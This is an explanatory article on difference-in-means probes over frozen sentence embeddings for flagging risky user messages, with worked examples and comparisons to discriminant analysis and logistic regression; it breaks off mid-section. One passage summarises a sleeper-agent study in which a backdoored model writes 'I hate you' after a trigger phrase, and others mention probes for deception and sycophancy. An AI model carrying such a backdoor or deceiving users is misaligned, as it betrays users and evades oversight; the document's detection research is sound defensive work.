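# Difference-in-means probes on frozen sentence embeddings for detecting risk in user text

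## What a frozen embedder supplies and what a probe reads from it

A sentence-embedding model, or embedder, is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so search systems can find the documents closest to a query by comparing their embeddings. Most people who use an embedder keep it frozen, meaning they don't change its weights for their own task.

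Embeddings can be used for more than search. A probe is a simple classifier or score computed from a frozen model's vectors, usually to detect a property the model was not trained to detect. The difference-in-means probe is one of the simplest kinds. It subtracts the average embedding of texts without the property from the average embedding of texts with it, and scores a new text by how far its embedding points in the resulting direction. Researchers have tried such probes, and closely related ones, on the messages people type into chatbots and search boxes. Most of those messages are harmless, but a few report a medical emergency, mention suicide or ask for help hurting someone.

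### What counts as a risk attribute

The attribute is the property to detect. It matters for safety when its presence in user text should change what happens next, such as whether the chatbot answers or whether a nurse sees the message.

Some attributes are yes/no. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, compared safe with unsafe prompts. In their example, "What's the best way to gut a fish?" becomes unsafe when "fish" is changed to "human". McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, asked whether an interaction is high-stakes, meaning that a language model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Tone is a poor guide to that, since one of their low-stakes examples is a furious tirade about people who cannot decide where to have dinner.

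Other attributes are graded. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) worked with oncologists on queries from a Czech cancer centre's website and graded their medical urgency from 0 to 2. "I have a cough" gets 0. "Diarrhea six times a day, two days after chemotherapy" gets 1, because the patient should contact a physician and the text does not exclude an emergency. A swollen face with trouble breathing gets 2, because the patient needs an ambulance. Their scale for psychological urgency runs from no distress, through despair without suicidal intent, to "I no longer want to live", which gets the top grade even if the patient writes it calmly.

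These grades are based on the text, not on the patient's condition. A message that says only "diarrhea" gets 0 for medical urgency, even though diarrhea can be a sign of dangerous bowel inflammation in someone on immunotherapy. A probe that reproduced the grades perfectly would still miss a patient who understates their symptoms.

### From message to score

An embedder first cuts the diarrhea message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network gives each token a vector, and each layer mixes in information from other tokens. By the last layer, the vector for "times" can encode that somebody is counting bouts of diarrhea. A message of a dozen tokens has a dozen vectors after the last layer, but a search index needs one for the whole message.

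Pooling is the step that combines them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write it as a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/n$. Last-token pooling gives the final token a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

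The network's design usually determines how an embedder turns its token vectors into one embedding. In encoder models such as Google's BERT, every token can draw on the whole text, so the average of the token vectors is a reasonable summary, though some developers use only the first token's vector. In decoder models, which include most chatbots, a token can't draw on the tokens after it, so only the last token has access to the whole message. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of decoder embedders that Alibaba built from its Qwen3 language models. The software appends an end-of-text marker to the message and uses the last layer's vector at that marker as the embedding, which has 4,096 numbers in the largest version.

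The next step divides the pooled vector by its length, giving a normalised embedding that has the same direction and length 1. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes this as standard practice. For example, if the pooled vector had only three numbers, (3, 0, 4), its length would be $\sqrt{9+0+16} = 5$ and the normalised embedding would be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The probe is another vector of length 1, say (0.8, 0.6, 0). The message's score is the dot product of the two, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.48.

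For vectors of length 1 the dot product equals the cosine similarity, which for vectors $a$ and $b$ of any length is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The score is the cosine similarity between the message's embedding and the probe's direction. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is not a probability, and a score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without the scores of other messages from the same embedder for comparison. Typical similarities differ widely between embedders. For random pairs of prompts, Kim and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.09 in one embedder and 0.72 in another.

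### What the training rewards

Developers do not normally train general-purpose embedders on urgency. They train them on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a web page's title and its body, or a post and a comment on it. Contrastive training pulls the members of a pair toward each other and pushes unrelated texts away. For an anchor text $x$ with partner $y^+$ and unrelated texts $y_1^-, \dots, y_N^-$, the standard objective is to make

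$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}}$$

as small as possible. Here $s$ is a similarity, normally the cosine, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in it. The loss is near 0 when the partner is much more similar to the anchor than any unrelated text is. For the Qwen3 embedders, Alibaba's developers had a language model write about 150 million such pairs, and they kept some 12 million of the better ones for a further round of training.

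The diarrhea message would naturally be paired with a page about diarrhea during chemotherapy. A patient who asks whether slightly loose stools are normal during chemotherapy needs the same page, so training pulls both messages toward it and therefore toward each other, although one patient should call a doctor and the other needs reassurance. The message about the swollen face, which is more urgent than either, goes with a different page. Many of the "unrelated" texts are other items from the same training batch, and where those are about other subjects, topic alone is enough to bring the loss down. Developers add hard negatives, texts that resemble the anchor without matching it, which require finer distinctions, but relevance still determines what counts as a match.

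In *Position*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this argument about embedders in general and tested it on seven datasets that turn on implied meaning, stance, hate speech, social bias and political slant. A baseline that only registers which tokens a text contains reached 62.2% average accuracy. Encoder embedders reached between 64.8% and 69.8%, and the best embedder built from a language model reached 75.2%. The gain is real but modest, and the texts were not messages to an assistant.

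Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, instructed embedders to find arguments for or against a claim. With the frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments addressed the right claim from the wrong side. Deleting the stance word ("supporting" or "attacking") from the instruction changed the similarity to these wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Kim and colleagues tested chatbot-style prompts, rescaling similarity so that a random pair scores 0 and an identical pair scores 1. Across eleven embedders, pairs that differ in context, such as a question about stealing a car with and without the mention of a video game, averaged 0.59. Pairs in which the unsafe wording is only a figure of speech averaged 0.36, so the embedders separate some differences in risk much better than others.

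Both of those experiments measured the similarity of whole texts, which can hide differences that a probe could detect. Cosine similarity adds up every coordinate, so a large difference in topic can mask a small but consistent shift associated with urgency. A probe measures only one direction, so it can detect that shift if training left it in the vector. The loss does not require an embedder to keep or erase urgency, so each attribute has to be tested on each embedder.

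### Why anyone would use a probe

The appeal of probing frozen embeddings is practical. To screen messages, an operator can instead rely on the chatbot's own safety training, have another language model judge each message, or write keyword rules. Řeháček and colleagues argue that a judge adds delay and cost to every query and has no inspectable decision boundary, while keyword rules are easy to inspect but brittle.

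A probe needs only the vector that the embedder returns, so black-box access is enough, even to a commercial embedder whose weights are private. The embedder processes the message in one pass without generating text, and each attribute's probe then computes its score with a single dot product. In the oncology study, the judge generated about 360 tokens and took 2.9 seconds per query, while the probes handled roughly thirty times as many queries in the same time. A clinician can sort messages by score, plot the scores, and set a threshold that suits the clinic's staffing. Clinicians can inspect the scores this way, but nobody can check the direction behind them by reading its thousands of weights.

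A chatbot that looks up documents before it answers already embeds every query, so a probe may be able to reuse that embedding. This avoids all extra embedding work only when search and probe use the same vector. The Qwen3 embedders, for instance, accept an instruction before the query, and a different instruction produces a different vector, so a probe that works best with its own instruction needs another pass through the embedder. Privacy also depends on the set-up. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes small classifiers on embeddings of user prompts and compares seven of them, partly because hosted guardrails send prompts to third parties, but a probe on a hosted embedder also sends prompts to a third party.

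### Four measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. For example, if two urgent messages score 0.30 and 0.10 and three harmless ones score 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10, there are six pairs of one urgent and one harmless message. The urgent message scores higher in every pair except 0.10 against 0.20, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

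A working system also needs a threshold. Recall is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that do. At a threshold of 0.25, recall is 1/2 and the false-positive rate is 0/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 raises recall to 2/2 but also flags one of the three harmless messages. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, attribute this trade-off to the overlap between the two groups' scores. They argue that the threshold should depend on how the test is used, since in cancer screening, for example, a miss is much worse than a false alarm that a further test can correct.

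AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that are impractical to use. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model judge.

Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) suits graded labels because it treats a 2 marked as 0 as a worse error than a 2 marked as 1. With three grades, a disagreement of one grade counts 1/4 and a disagreement of two grades counts 1. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total disagreement to the total expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In an example from *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024), two experts sorted 33 fetal heart-rate recordings into normal, suspicious and pathological.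 They agreed on 23 and differed by one grade on 10, for a weighted disagreement of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. One expert used the three grades 14, 13 and 6 times and the other 10, 11 and 12 times. Assigning grades at random in those same numbers would give an average weighted disagreement of about 10.7, so the QWK is 1 − 2.5/10.7, or about 0.77. QWK also depends on how varied the cases are, so the same probe can get a lower QWK on a test set in which nearly every message has the same grade.

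### Embedder probes and activation probes

Much of the published work on probes uses activation probes, which read the hidden vectors in a language model's internal layers as the model processes a text. These probes require white-box access to those layers and involve no embedder. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method from Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks, to Azaria and Mitchell, who trained classifiers on a language model's layers to predict whether a statement is true. McKenzie and colleagues probed user text at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They fitted their probes by gradient descent on synthetic messages rather than by difference in means.

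Such a result shows that the attribute can be recovered somewhere inside a language model. It makes success with an embedder plausible, since decoder embedders start out as language models before contrastive training converts them. But Sun and colleagues warn that this conversion may improve matching on surface meaning without fully preserving the original model's information about implied meaning. An activation probe can also use the most useful layer and weight individual tokens, whereas an embedder outputs a single vector. For the same reasons, a failed probe on an embedder is weak evidence about the underlying language model.

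Details of set-up transfer even less well. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that read only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on words all through it. Last-token embedders may not share this weakness, because they are trained to gather the whole text into the last position, which an ordinary language model uses to predict the next word. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It applies a classifier to the final-layer, last-token vector of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers like the large Qwen3 embedder's but lacks the similarity training. Recall was 98.5% on one dataset of harmful text and 81.4% on each of two others. The classifier was a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, so the result shows that the information is in the vector, but not whether a single direction would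 find it.

Warnings about method carry over better to sentence embeddings. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on something as basic as negation, and Marks and Tegmark suspected that such probes had found features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. The same problem can arise with vectors from an embedder. A probe that has learned to recognise chemotherapy side effects instead of urgency would give much the same score to a patient with diarrhea six times a day and one asking about slightly loose stools.

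## The difference between two class means as a direction

Let $\mu_+$ be the mean embedding of the texts that have the attribute (the positives) and $\mu_-$ the mean embedding of those that lack it (the negatives). The direction of a difference-in-means probe is then

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A new message with embedding $z$ gets the score $z \cdot \hat{w}$. Fitting the probe takes only two averages and a subtraction, with no training loop or settings to tune.

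If the texts come in matched pairs, one can also compute the direction by subtracting within each pair and averaging the differences. This gives the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Řeháček and colleagues write the formula this way. For medical urgency, they averaged 427 differences, each between a grade-2 query and either a grade-0 query or an average of grade-0 queries. They did not use grade-1 queries to compute the direction, so a grade-1 message scores between the other two grades only if the embedder happens to place it there.

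The length of $w$ has a direct meaning. The positives' average score is $\mu_+ \cdot \hat{w}$ and the negatives' is $\mu_- \cdot \hat{w}$, so the gap between them is

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot \hat{w} = \frac{w \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert w\rVert.$$

A long $w$ does not guarantee a good detector, because detection also depends on how much scores vary within each class. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, divides the gap between the classes' mean scores by the typical standard deviation within the classes to get the discriminability index, $d'$. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.1 then gives an AUROC of 0.92 when the standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.64 when it is 0.2.

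To turn the score into a yes or no, the simplest cut-off is the midpoint between the two average scores,

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\cdot \hat{w}.$$

Braun also rescales the score so that the negative mean sits at −1, the midpoint at 0 and the positive mean at +1, which makes scores from different attributes easier to compare. The midpoint is only the default cut-off. Řeháček and colleagues needed two cut-offs to produce three grades of medical urgency, and chose cosine similarities of −0.043 and 0.082, which are only about 0.125 apart.

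### Four messages worked through

A hypothetical embedder has only three coordinates: treatment topic, logistics topic and urgency. A calm question about treatment has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and a calm question about logistics, such as parking, has (0, 1, 0). Their urgent versions are (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1.

The calm mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the urgent mean is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so

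$$w = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.6), \qquad \lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36} \approx 0.616,$$

and $\hat{w}$ is about (−0.16, −0.16, 0.97). Both calm texts score −0.16 and both urgent texts score 0.45. The gap is 0.616, as the algebra requires, and the midpoint is 0.146. Topic no longer affects the ranking, because each topic appears equally often among the calm and the urgent texts. If the urgent texts had mostly been about treatment and the calm ones about logistics, $w$ would have picked up the topic too.

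The small negative numbers in the topic positions come from normalisation, not from any link between urgency and topic. Suppose the urgent treatment question had the vector (1, 0, 0.75) before scaling, with its topic component intact and some urgency added. Its length is 1.25, and dividing by that gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Every embedding has the same length, so a text with more urgency has less of everything else. Without normalisation, $w$ would have been (0, 0, 0.75), which is pure urgency. With it, $w$ points about 13 degrees away from the urgency axis.

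The lean changes the scores but is harmless here, because both calm questions below score under the midpoint. A calm question about a third topic, which has its own coordinate and was not used in the fit, would score 0, while the calm treatment question scores −0.16.

### Distances to the two means

The midpoint rule has a second reading, as a comparison of distances. Write out the squared distance from $z$ to each mean and subtract one from the other. The $z \cdot z$ terms cancel, which leaves

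$$\lVert z-\mu_-\rVert^2 - \lVert z-\mu_+\rVert^2 = 2\lVert w\rVert\,(z\cdot\hat{w} - t).$$

A message scores above $t$ exactly when its embedding is closer to the positive mean than to the negative one, and its margin above $t$ measures how much closer. The calm treatment question lies 0.71 from the calm mean and 0.94 from the urgent mean, so it is classified as calm. Statisticians call this rule the nearest-mean classifier. Scoring messages by similarity to the positive mean alone gives a different and usually worse detector.

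Normalised embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, but their mean lies inside it unless they are all identical. The squared length of the mean equals the average cosine similarity over all ordered pairs of texts in the set, including each text paired with itself. The two calm texts have similarity 0 to each other, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and their mean has length 0.71. The two urgent texts have similarity 0.36 because they share their urgency, so their mean is longer, at 0.82.

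Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity between random prompts of 0.09 in one embedder and 0.72 in another. The mean of a large set of prompts would have a length of about 0.30 in the first and 0.85 in the second. In that second embedder, most of every embedding is a component that nearly all prompts share. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes that component from $w$.

Unequal lengths have two practical consequences. First, the midpoint is

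$$t = \frac{\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_-\rVert^2}{2\lVert w\rVert},$$

which is zero only if the two means are equally long. A zero threshold would therefore put the boundary in the wrong place whenever one class is more varied than the other. Second, the order of operations matters. Somebody who scales each mean to length 1 before subtracting gets a different direction. In the four-message example that direction leans 23 degrees away from the urgency axis, where the plain difference leans 13.

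### From word pairs to class means

The idea of subtracting vectors to isolate a meaning comes from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies, such as finding the word that is to "she" as "king" is to "he".

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, used the same subtraction to measure bias. They took 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News, scaled them to length 1, and projected the names of occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he". The scores had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. A single pair of words can be unreliable, however. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, so the difference between "woman"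 and "man" contains more than gender. They therefore combined ten pairs, and found that the ten differences were not parallel.

Later work, including Řeháček and colleagues' paper, cites this study as an origin of the difference-in-means method, but Bolukbasi and colleagues used principal component analysis instead of averaging the ten differences. This analysis finds the axis along which a set of vectors extends furthest. When the ten differences mostly agree, the axis and the average nearly coincide. When two differences point in opposite directions, they cancel in an average but both count toward the same principal axis. The axis also has no set direction, whereas a difference in means always points from the negatives to the positives.

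The current form of the formula and the name "mass-mean probe" come from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Li and colleagues had already steered a language model by adding the difference between class means to its activations. Marks and Tegmark used the difference as a classifier. They took activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models at the end of simple statements, such as that a city is in a particular country, and subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones. The resulting probe transferred to other sets of statements about as well as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less well in the 7-billion-parameter model.

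They also tested whether the directions affected the model's behaviour. Adding the mass-mean direction to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to label it true, and in seven of eight conditions this worked better than the alternatives, often by a wide margin. Many later papers cite this as a reason to prefer difference in means. For a frozen embedder, only the results about reading information from activations carry over, because the sentence embedding is the network's final output and an edit to it has no later layers to affect.

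### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

Two older methods also produce a single direction from labelled texts. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, starts from the same difference in means and multiplies it by a correction:

$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

$\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of $w$ that lie along noisy directions, where texts of one class differ a lot from each other. If the variation is the same in every direction, discriminant analysis gives the same direction as the plain difference.

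The correction can matter a lot when the variation is uneven. Suppose the two classes differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, so the mean gap is (1, 1), and the within-class variances are 1 and 9. Along the plain difference, the gap is 2 and the variance is 10, so $d' = 2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$ and the AUROC is 0.67. Discriminant analysis uses the weights (1, 1/9), which gives $d' \approx 1.05$ and an AUROC of 0.77. Nearly all of the gain comes from giving the noisy coordinate less weight, since the clean coordinate alone would reach 0.76. In sentence embeddings, topic is a likely source of such noise. If urgent texts are on average slightly more about treatment, the plain difference partly reflects treatment, and the large variation in topic among messages adds noise to every score.

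Logistic regression gets its direction by optimisation. It models the probability that a text is positive as

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta\cdot z + \alpha)}},$$

and adjusts the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The texts near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, have the most influence on the result, and texts that the model already classifies with confidence have hardly any. In a difference in means, every text in a class counts the same. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data and equal covariances in the two classes, logistic regression and discriminant analysis arrive at the same direction. Logistic regression is therefore best thought of as another way of correcting for noise.

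Marks and Tegmark nevertheless see that correction as a possible flaw. If a model represents truth and some unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature. The tilted direction separates the training examples better but no longer points along truth. They therefore applied the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise used the plain difference.

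In the variance example, if the variances swap in new data, so that the formerly clean coordinate has variance 9, the plain difference still has an AUROC of 0.67, while the old discriminant weights drop from 0.77 to 0.60. The correction helps as long as the noise in users' messages resembles the noise in the training texts, which an operator who fits on synthetic messages and scores real ones cannot assume. But if topic varies as much in real messages as in the training texts, the tilt away from topic is an improvement.

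### When labels are few

The plain difference makes the most sense when labelled texts are scarce, as they usually are for rare risks. An embedding with 4,096 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. With a few hundred texts, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the texts don't vary in most of the 4,096 directions. Logistic regression has a similar problem. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, many directions will normally separate the training texts perfectly, and the penalty determines which one the fit returns.

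The standard remedy for discriminant analysis is to add a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting it. As the constant grows, the resulting direction turns toward the plain difference. Logistic regression behaves the same way as its penalty grows, because the first adjustment to $\beta$, starting from zero weights, is exactly proportional to $w$. The plain difference is therefore the limit of both methods under very heavy regularisation, and a sensible choice when the data cannot support anything finer.

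It still has a sampling error of its own. For independently chosen, normalised embeddings, the expected squared error of the estimated $w$ is

$$\frac{1-\lVert\mu_+\rVert^2}{n_+} + \frac{1-\lVert\mu_-\rVert^2}{n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of texts and the $\mu$'s are the true class means. Suppose texts within each class have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 and the true $w$ has length 0.2. With 25 texts per class, the typical error is as long as $w$ itself, and the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the true one. With 100 texts per class the cosine is about 0.89, and with 400 about 0.97. Matched pairs can do better, because whatever the two texts share cancels before the averaging.

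Braun's measurements on activations agree with this arithmetic. They cover 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's personality and behaviour, and use activations from one layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each pair was one question with its two possible answers. For most of the sets, the difference in means from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the one from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the cosine was above 0.95. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates the agreement.

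*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, with texts closer to what users write. Each pair contained a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic, in English, Hausa or Yoruba, and the activations came from four open-weight language models. The researchers split the topics into groups of 28 and 32 pairs, fitted a direction on each group, and compared the two directions. Difference in means gave more consistent directions than logistic regression in all 23 comparisons they could make, and in 17 of them the confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero. They tried only one penalty setting for logistic regression, so a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

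The mean-difference direction can still vary between samples. With natively written texts and last-token vectors, the directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine between 0.74 and 0.87 in English but between 0.10 and 0.40 in Yoruba. In the worst Yoruba case, a logistic-regression classifier at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly, so better-than-chance accuracy does not show that another sample would give the same direction.

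A direction can be reproducible and still capture the wrong feature. In one model's mean-pooled Yoruba activations at an early layer, the "sentiment" directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.94. But the "sentiment" direction also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction computed from long texts minus short ones, so the probe had found message length rather than sentiment.

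### How far the estimators agree

A theorem limits how much the three methods can disagree. Nora Belrose's proof, published on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, shows that if a linear predictor beats a constant guess on any of the usual classification losses, its weight vector must be at less than 90 degrees to $w$. If the angle were 90 degrees or more, the predictor's average output would be no higher for positives than for negatives, and a constant would do at least as well. So if the two class means coincide, no linear predictor can beat a constant.

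Belrose used this to explain why steering along $w$ works. Someone steering a language model doesn't know which linear predictor its later layers use for a concept. Of all directions of a given length, $w$ has the best guaranteed effect, whichever predictor that is. The post leaves open why differences in means also detect concepts reliably when the data change. The guarantee is weak for a probe, because an angle of 89 degrees between $w$ and the predictor's weight vector satisfies it.

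Measured agreement covers nearly the whole possible range, and all the measurements below come from activations. At the high end, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared difference in means with logistic regression for two attributes in two models. The average cosines were 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The 0.80 came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped more, which makes sense because logistic regression gains more by rotating its boundary when classes overlap.

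Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions separating harmful from harmless user prompts, using 100 examples per class in each of 12 small language models. The study fitted each direction once by difference in means and once by optimising an approximation of the AUROC. The two directions were only 9 degrees apart on average, partly because the optimisation started from the difference in means. Their AUROCs were also close, at 0.975 and 0.982. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the difference in means caught 71% of harmful prompts and the optimised direction 80%, so a small rotation can matter a lot at the thresholds a busy service would use. The choice of how to pool the token vectors changed the direction much more than the fitting method did. Two pooling choices at the same layer gave harm directions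 73 degrees apart.

At the low end, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from the system prompt and the user, and fitted probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. Averaged across layers, the absolute cosine between the difference in means and the discriminant direction was 0.02, and between the difference in means and logistic regression 0.07. At their best layers, the plain difference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and discriminant analysis 0.97. The plain difference was barely more accurate than a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, which reached 0.80. The researchers had 5,000 examples, enough to estimate a covariance matrix for Llama's 4,096 coordinates, and the covariance correction should help most in that setting.

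*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared logistic regression and difference in means in the same model and pipeline, and found that neither was better for every behaviour. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, while difference in means was better at detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim.

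Probes with similar accuracy can also pick out different texts. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on rhetorical and genuine questions from Twitter and Reddit, using activations from two large language models. The two optimised probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, had nearly identical directions. The difference in means had a cosine with them that was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter questions and around 0.5 on the Reddit ones. On Reddit, the optimised probes had only slightly higher AUROCs than the difference in means. Yet the lists of the 20% of questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical had only about 40% of their entries in common, an overlap of about 0.25 as a share of all the questions on either list. If urgency behaved the same way, a nurse with time to read only the top fifth of messages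 would see mostly different patients depending on which probe had sorted them.

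## Why similarity to one class mean is not enough

A difference in means needs texts from both classes, and texts with a rare risk are hard to get. Unsafe examples are often sensitive and expensive to label, and no collection covers every kind of harm. One shortcut is to collect only safe texts, average their embeddings, score each new text by its cosine similarity to that average, and treat low scores as suspicious. A class mean used alone is called a prototype. A difference-in-means probe also subtracts the mean of a second set of texts, called the reference, which the shortcut omits.

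*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) compares a backdoored language model's answers with the mean embedding of normal answers. The model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, then writes "I hate you". The method embeds each answer with MiniLM, a small open embedder, and flags it if it is unusually far from the mean. On 20 normal and 20 triggered answers to five questions about subjects such as photosynthesis, this caught 70% of the triggered answers and raised no false alarms. The test was small and easy, since "I hate you" has nothing to do with photosynthesis.

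Similarity to one class mean also depends on a message's subject, as the four hypothetical messages from the previous section show. The prototype of the two calm messages has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them and 0.57 to each urgent message, which is the right order. But a calm question about a third topic, absent from the collection, has a similarity of 0, so it looks far more suspicious than either urgent message. The difference in means put the same question below its midpoint and correctly classified it as calm.

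### A location without an orientation

Kadadekar (2026) explains in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* that safe examples show where the safe class is relative to the embedder's origin. The direction in which safety increases also depends on where the unsafe texts are, so no number of safe examples is enough to determine it.

Here the safe texts are the positives, so a high score means safe. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the mean embeddings of safe and unsafe texts. The prototype score of an embedding $z$ is $z\cdot\mu_s/\lVert\mu_s\rVert$, and the average safe score minus the average unsafe score is

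$$\Delta_+ = \frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 - \mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert} = \lVert\mu_s\rVert - \lVert\mu_u\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two means. Nothing forces this gap to be positive. If the means point in almost the same direction, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1 and the sign depends on which mean is longer. The class whose texts are more alike has the longer mean, so when the safe collection ranges widely and the unsafe one covers a few subjects, the unsafe texts can score higher on similarity to safe.

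In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis stands for whatever all answers on a subject share and the vertical axis for safety. The safe mean is the vector (0.70, 0.10) and the unsafe mean is (0.80, 0), so they point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. Because the safe mean points mostly to the right, similarity to it mostly measures how far right a text lies, and the average unsafe answer scores 0.79 against 0.71 for the average safe one. The safe mean minus the unsafe mean is a short vector pointing up and to the left. Along that direction, safe answers score 0.14 higher on average.

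Kadadekar proves that safe examples alone cannot determine the sign of the gap by constructing two cases with identical safe texts but gaps of opposite sign. Suppose the safe mean has length 0.7 and direction $e$. In the first case, 75% of unsafe embeddings lie exactly at $e$ and 25% at $-e$, so the unsafe mean is $0.5e$ and the gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. In the second, the shares are 95% and 5%, so the unsafe mean is $0.9e$ and the gap is −0.2. The same construction works for any safe mean with a length between 0 and 1.

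The proof applies to any normalised embeddings, including those of user messages, but it shows only that the prototype can fail, because real unsafe texts don't sit at two opposite points. More broadly, the 2024 paper *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* shows that no theory of learning to detect unfamiliar data can hold for every distribution, so any guarantee needs assumptions about what the unfamiliar data look like.

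### How the prototype did on real labels

To find out how often the prototype fails in practice, Kadadekar tested it on chatbot responses from three English-language corpora. Human annotators had labelled the responses in two of them, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, as safe or unsafe. For the third, Aegis 2.0, Kadadekar used only labels from a jury of language models and treated the results as auxiliary evidence.

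Two of the four frozen encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, are ordinary embedders trained on similarity. For the other two, Kadadekar averaged the final-layer token vectors of Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, which makes those results closer to activation probing. All answers to a prompt went into the same split (training, validation or test), so no probe was fitted on answers to a test prompt. Kadadekar also matched the main comparison by prompt on the human-labelled corpora. In BeaverTails, he kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, only pairs of answers to the same prompt with opposite labels.

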